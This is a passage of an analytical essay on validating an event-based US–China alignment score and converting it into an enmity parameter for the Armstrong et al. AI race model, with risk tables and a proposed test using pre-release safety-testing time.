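Trade provides weaker support. Among major economies, pairs with higher alignment scores trade more, after allowing for distance, shared borders and language, while pairs that vote alike trade less. That would make sense if votes don't reflect relations between two particular countries. However, when Fan and colleagues compare each pair only with itself over time, they find that countries trade more when they vote more alike.

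The figure of 0.06 also comes from ranking thousands of pairs of countries against one another within a single year, so it does not show whether the two measures move together over time for one pair. For the United States and China they do to some extent, but the voting measure dips sharply in the mid-1990s and barely changes as relations deteriorate after 2018. The voting measure is therefore of little use for checking a series about chip controls.

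### Comparing the score with newspaper indices

The Geopolitical Risk Index, by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, counts newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and military tensions. Fan compared it with the average severity of the conflicts in his database, weighted by the size of the economies involved. The yearly correlation was 0.31 for the United States and 0.50 for China.

The two measures diverged between 2017 and 2021. The event-based measure rose with the trade war and the technology restrictions, but the newspaper index stayed flat because its search terms are about military threats. Without those years, the correlation for the United States rises to 0.44. The newspaper index is a poor check on a score that consists largely of tariffs and chip bans, because it misses both, so the disagreement here counts in favour of event data. The monthly index of US–China tension by Rogers,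 Sun and Sun is a closer match because it concerns these two countries specifically.

Sullivan, in *Politics by numbers, part 2*, measured the tone of American and Chinese press coverage of each other's country from 2017 to 2024. The American press was more negative throughout. Chinese tone fell below neutral in early 2018, as American tariffs rose, which matches the event record. But tone on both sides was worst during the pandemic, and at the start of the pandemic GDELT recorded friendly visits between Wuhan and Chicago.

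Chinese press tone improved after the American election of November 2024 and peaked late that month. It did not predict Washington's December chip controls or Beijing's ban on mineral exports, both of which came within days of the peak.

A comparison is useful only if the two measures don't share errors. Sullivan's figures, The China Story's index and the monthly data on 12,766 pairs of countries from CEPII, a French research centre, all come from GDELT. If GDELT misreads an article, all three could contain the same mistake. Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* instead searches local newspapers through the Factiva archive, with search terms translated into 15 languages. It covers China, so it is a more independent check on a GDELT series.

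### The trade test

A sound score should also help predict outcomes other than political events. Fan and colleagues tested theirs on trade and found that a lasting improvement of one standard deviation in the score is associated with about 22 per cent more trade between two countries in the long run.

The study tested whether pairs of countries among 32 major economies trade more than usual after their relations improve. It related each pair's trade in later years to its current alignment score, controlling for both measures over the previous three years. It also removed the effects of anything constant about the pair, such as distance, and anything that affected one country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession.

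A permanent rise of one full unit in the score is associated with a rise of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of trade after 20 years. One standard deviation of the score is 0.26, so a permanent rise of that size is associated with a rise of about 0.20 (0.78 × 0.26) in the logarithm, or 22 per cent more trade. Most of the increase comes within ten years.

Several checks suggest that relations affect trade rather than the reverse. Trade did not already differ four to eight years before relations changed. Estimates based on changes in relations around leaders' unexpected deaths and close elections were similar but less precise. When falling transport costs raised trade, relations did not noticeably improve.

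The test could also be circular, because the score includes sanctions and tariffs, which reduce trade directly. However, a score based only on non-economic events had effects about as large and lasting as those of the full score. The general score therefore seems to capture something real about relations, although the test fits past data and is not a forecast.

The result does not validate a score for AI alone. It averages over hundreds of pairs of countries and about six decades. The AI series has one pair and 20 acts over about four years, which is too short a period to observe an effect that builds over a decade. The published list for 2024 contains none of that year's main AI acts, so the general score's success with trade cannot show that such acts have the right scores. Chip exports would also fall after a ban whatever score a coder gave it, so a fall in exports would not validate the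 score.

Applying the trade estimate to the AI acts gives an implausible answer. The five acts of 2026 raised the assumed alignment score by 0.068, mostly through talks, promises and one eased chip rule. If that rise lasted, the estimate would imply about 5 per cent more US–China trade in the long run.

An analyst needs to test an AI score against an outcome specific to AI, chosen before seeing the results. The number of joint papers by American and Chinese AI researchers is one candidate. Chip sales are unsuitable because the acts recorded in the log directly control them.

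### Attention, secrecy and state-controlled news

Records based on news contain more of whatever journalists cover. Wang and colleagues found that the protest databases agreed more closely on countries that appear often in the Western press, such as Brazil. The United States and China always get coverage, but the amount varies over time. *Timeline*, from the PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics, starts its chart of daily event counts only in 2013, when GDELT's coverage becomes continuous.

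The remedy is to choose the sources in advance and search them on a fixed schedule, whether or not AI is in the news. For the AI log, these would include the Federal Register, Chinese commerce ministry notices, both governments' readouts and the filings of the main chip companies. Each act then counts once, however many articles mention it.

Secret talks are harder to deal with because, as Lazer told Singer, an event that no newspaper or similar outlet reports will not appear in any of these databases, however important it is. Secrecy probably hides more cooperation than restriction, since companies have to know about a rule to obey it, while diplomats can meet quietly. So the record may make relations look worse than they are.

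An analyst cannot list secret talks but can test how much one round would change the average score. The seven AI acts of 2025 have an average illustrative score of −0.1. Adding one undisclosed round of talks, with an illustrative score of +4.5, would raise the average to +0.4, so "roughly neutral" is a safer description of 2025 than "slightly hostile". If talks come to light later, the analyst should enter them under the date they took place and keep the old version of the series so that readers can see what changed.

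Sullivan suggests that state control of the news may even be an advantage. Reporters Without Borders ranks China 172nd of 180 countries for press freedom, so the tone of Chinese reports probably reflects the government's view, while commercial American outlets may exaggerate to attract readers. This argument is reasonable for tone but weaker for a record of acts, because a government that controls its press can keep a concession out of the news or announce an agreement that the other side has not confirmed.

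For restrictions, the analyst can correct this by using the legal text. For agreements, the AI log's rule of scoring only what both governments' accounts support is already a safeguard. The analyst can also calculate the series twice, once from Chinese sources and once from American ones, and examine any act that makes the results differ.

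## Using the score as a measure of enmity in an AI race model

To convert an alignment score into a value for enmity, an analyst needs to know how enmity affects outcomes in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and how much those outcomes depend on its exact value.

### The race and its payoffs

Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance builds the AI first.

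After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity.

Under these payoffs, a team's enmity, e, is the highest risk of disaster it would accept to stop its rival from winning safely. If e is 0.6, the rival's safe victory is worth 0.4 to the team, the same as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of winning safely and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The team would therefore accept a disaster risk of up to 60 per cent. If e is 0.2, it would accept up to 20 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might one day tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind, which is consistent with both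 values.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, teams are close in skill, so a team can win by skimping on safety. When μ is large, skimping rarely changes who wins.

### What two teams do

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning.

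Suppose one team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity, so the extra chance of winning is worth (ε/μ) × s × e. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.6, both teams choose a safety level of 0.42, and the risk of disaster is 58 per cent.

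If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), where e is enmity, so weaker teams take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases.

The table applies the formulas to two levels of enmity.

| μ | What the teams know | Risk of disaster at e = 0.2 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.6 |
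|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neither capability | 0% | 58% |
| 0.5 | Their own capability | 72% | 79% |
| 0.5 | Both capabilities | 35% | 72% |
| 1 | Neither capability | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | Their own capability | 44% | 58% |
| 1 | Both capabilities | 19% | 48% |
| 2 | Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Their own capability | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | Both capabilities | 10% | 27% |

### From a score of −0.2 to an enmity

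The two columns of risks come from a single alignment score. The worked examples for 2024 and 2026 assumed a US–China score of about −0.2. The midpoint rule converts a score, S, into an enmity of (1 − S)/2, which runs from 0 for perfect relations to 1 for the worst possible. It is named for the enmity of 0.5 it gives neutral relations, and it turns −0.2 into 0.6. The reversal rule changes the sign of the score, so neutral relations get an enmity of 0 and −0.2 becomes 0.2.

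Neither rule is obviously wrong, but when μ is 0.5 and the teams know neither team's capability, the model predicts no risk under one and a disaster more often than not under the other. When each team knows its own capability, the choice of rule changes the risk by only 7 percentage points. Event data cannot help an analyst decide which row of the table applies, because they contain no information about μ or about what the teams know.

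Each rule also gives odd results elsewhere on the scale. The average pair of large economies scored +0.32 in 2010–2024. The midpoint rule gives such a pair an enmity of 0.34, more than the reversal rule gives the United States and China. The reversal rule gives it −0.32, which would mean that each country prefers the other's victory to its own, so an analyst has to replace negative values with zero. The two rules agree only at a score of −1.

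Later versions of the model add to the problem. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues make their practical advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built such a model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Its rivals are states, and luck plays a part, so the better performer does not always win. They call the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness". When decisiveness is close to zero, states take no risks however hostile they are, but when it is high, the race can reach its maximum danger at fairly low enmity.

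Using changes in the score instead of its level avoids part of the difficulty. Under both rules, enmity rises when the score falls, except among friendly pairs under the reversal rule, where it stays at zero. But the size of the rise depends on the rule. With μ at 1 and both capabilities public, a fall of 0.26 (as large as the one around the 2018 trade war) that ends at −0.2 raises the risk from 40 to 48 per cent under the midpoint rule and from 0 to 19 per cent under the reversal rule.

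Some questions depend on the level of enmity, so knowing how it has changed is not enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In it, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial leader does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. An analyst who knew only that US–China relations had worsened could not tell from the earlier model whether a wider American lead would raise or lower the risk.

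Calibrating even a linear rule for converting the score into enmity requires at least two cases in which someone has measured both. Historical cases provide rankings of enmity at best. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany. This implies that enmity was greater toward Germany than toward Britain, but it doesn't give a numerical value for either.

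A more direct method would be to ask officials or AI executives what risk of disaster they would accept to avoid a certain, safe victory by the other side. That risk is e. People may not answer honestly, but the question is at least about the right quantity.

### Conduct as evidence of preference

The score records behaviour rather than preferences such as enmity, and this is a more serious problem than its units. A government can treat a rival politely and still dread its victory.

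Economists routinely infer preferences from choices, and there is some evidence that the score reflects how people feel. Fan and colleagues compared it with Pew Research Center surveys of how people in one country view another. When relations between two large economies improved, attitudes improved slightly. A rise of 0.26 in the score, about the size of the trade-war deterioration, went with a rise of about 0.04 on an attitude index that runs from 0 to 1. The surveys also measure the views of the public, who will not decide how carefully to test a powerful AI.

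Choices reveal a preference best when they involve giving something up. A government that delayed its own AI programme to make it safer, knowing that its rival might win as a result, would reveal much about its enmity. Event data record almost no choices like this, and an ordinary tariff or summit is weak evidence of how the same government would choose between safety and winning.

### Fear and the wish to lead

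Chip controls are among the lowest-scoring acts in the AI log, but Washington may have imposed them out of fear or ambition rather than hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as the opportunity cost of losing, which can be high because two states are already rivals or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. Fear counts as enmity under this definition, so the motive behind a chip control matters less.

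The reply creates a new difficulty. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state has little to lose if a rival, even a bitter one, builds the next fighter jet first. The same alignment score should therefore correspond to low enmity over jets and high enmity over powerful AI. Enmity could also rise for years as AI becomes more capable, even if the two governments treat each other exactly as before. A rule that calculates enmity from the alignment score alone can't capture these differences.

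*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures rivalry differently, using a "rivalry coefficient" for a contest in which states value being ahead more than they value safety. If the coefficient is positive, a state loses security by pausing while its opponent continues. An event score converted into enmity would not fit this model, because a state can care a great deal about its lead and still consider a rival's safe success much better than a disaster.

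If chip controls work, they also hold back the rival's capability, an effect the score cannot measure. Suppose both capabilities are public, enmity is 0.6 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety level is 0.5. A chip control widens the lead to 0.45, and the resentment it causes raises enmity to 0.7. The leader's safety level rises to 0.64. These numbers are invented, but they show that a chip control can make the race safer in the model, while an analyst who entered only the lower alignment score would conclude the opposite.

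### Cheap talks

Talks require little of a government, so they are weak evidence that its enmity has fallen. Counting only deeds would overcorrect for this, because friendly deeds are rare between most governments and many ordinary relationships would look hostile. In Fan and colleagues' list for 2024, counting only deeds leaves four hostile acts with a mean of −7.1. If every year looked like that, the alignment score would settle at −0.71, and enmity would be 0.86 by the midpoint rule or 0.71 by the reversal rule.

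A better approach is to keep talks in the score and check whether actions follow. If restrictions usually ease in the year after a round of talks, the positive score for talks is justified. If nothing changes, an analyst has a reason to reduce it.

Even sincere talks could increase the danger in this model, because they may reveal capabilities. With μ at 2 and enmity at 0.6, the risk is 21 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 27 per cent when both capabilities are public. A dialogue that made them public would have to bring enmity down to about 0.46 to return the risk to 21 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

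### Companies and states

Event data describe governments, but companies build the leading AI systems. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms as the teams, so enmity becomes a measure of how a firm compares a competitor's victory with a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs compete for a commercial prize, and adding more labs makes each one race harder.

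Counting countries instead of companies as teams can cause as large an error as choosing the wrong conversion rule. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), so enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect it only through their product. Six teams with an enmity of 0.2 therefore face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 0.6.

US–China data also leave out agreements between companies and their own government. On 29 September 2026, four days after Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's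 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk through safety work but would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The US–China score would not reflect these effects, even though they would bear on the risk of disaster.

The best argument for using state-level data is that governments shape the race among companies. They decide who can buy chips, and in a crisis they might direct the work themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, which has states as players, would then fit well. Until then, a sensible model would have one enmity between companies in the same country and another between companies in different countries. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single enmity for all teams but mention separate ones as a possible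 refinement. The US–China score could help estimate only the cross-border enmity.

### Avoiding a circular test

If an analyst uses chip controls to show that enmity is high, the same controls can't also test whether enmity explains racing, because the model would pass whatever happened. A similar problem arises when researchers set the level of rivalry to match the behaviour it is meant to explain. Gan assumes that labs use half their computing power for research, then sets their sensitivity to the contest at the value that produces this share. That is a legitimate way to illustrate a model, but the fitted value isn't evidence that rivalry causes labs to use so much of their computing power for research.

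The remedy is to predict technology policy or safety from earlier events that have nothing to do with technology. Fan and colleagues provide a template by scoring economic and non-economic events separately. The two scores correlate at only 0.38 among large economies, so the non-economic score differs substantially from the economic one.

Leaving out economic events can make a hostile year look slightly friendly. Of the seven US–China acts published for 2024, Fan and colleagues class four as non-economic: the three meetings and China's drills around Taiwan. Those four have a mean score of +0.9, compared with −2.4 for all seven. This is another reason to use changes in the score rather than its level. A delay does not remove all contamination, because a dispute over chips in one year can worsen military relations in the next.

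Using the score to predict restrictions would also not test the race model, because the model's distinctive claim is that enmity makes teams less careful. A test has to measure care. Fan and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation fall in the alignment score goes with a 1.4 percentage point rise in the probability of sanctions, and the results were similar when they used only non-economic events. Bad relations probably do lead to restrictions, but they would do so even if nobody were racing to build AI.

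### A possible test

One rough measure of care is the number of days a company spends testing a leading AI model for safety before releasing it. An analyst would have to collect these figures, and the test could then run as follows:

1. Remove every act on technology or trade from the US–China record and calculate a score for each quarter from the rest.
2. Record the testing time for each leading model released by an American or Chinese company, and average it by country and quarter.
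3. Estimate the equation: change in testing time = a + b × change in the score in the previous quarter + c × the country's position in the race + other controls.
4. Check whether testing time had already begun to change before relations did. If it had, something else probably caused both.

The race model predicts that b is positive, meaning that testing gets longer after relations improve and shorter after they worsen.

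Position in the race needs its own term because it may matter more than hostility. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They varied the maximum risk to players who chose the unsafe kind, from 10 to 90 per cent, but not how the players felt about each other. Neither the difference between the two higher risk levels nor a player's taste for risk had a significant effect. In exploratory analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. Unlike in the race model, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, the experiment suggests that people may cut corners because they are losing, even without enmity.

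The other controls should include progress in safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms and finds that faster safety progress makes them more likely to pace themselves than to race, even if how they regard each other doesn't change. Better tools could also shorten testing without making it less thorough.

A clearly negative b would mean that companies consistently tested for longer after relations got worse. This would count against the model, in which higher enmity either lowers safety or leaves it unchanged in all three information cases.

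Finding no effect would be harder to interpret. When the teams know neither team's capability and μ is at least twice the enmity, both already choose complete safety, so a small change in enmity makes no difference. The period from 2023 to 2026 also has only 16 quarters, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

If b is positive, the analyst should also repeat the test on software for which being first brings little advantage, because in the model enmity matters most when winning is worth a lot. If testing times for that software shorten just as much when relations worsen, the cause is probably something more general, such as tighter budgets.

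A negative result could also mean that the model is right but the score is a bad measure of enmity. Asking the same officials or executives the gamble question every quarter would help to show which is wrong. The model would probably be wrong if their answers showed enmity rising but testing time did not fall, and the score would be a bad measure if it did not match their answers at all.
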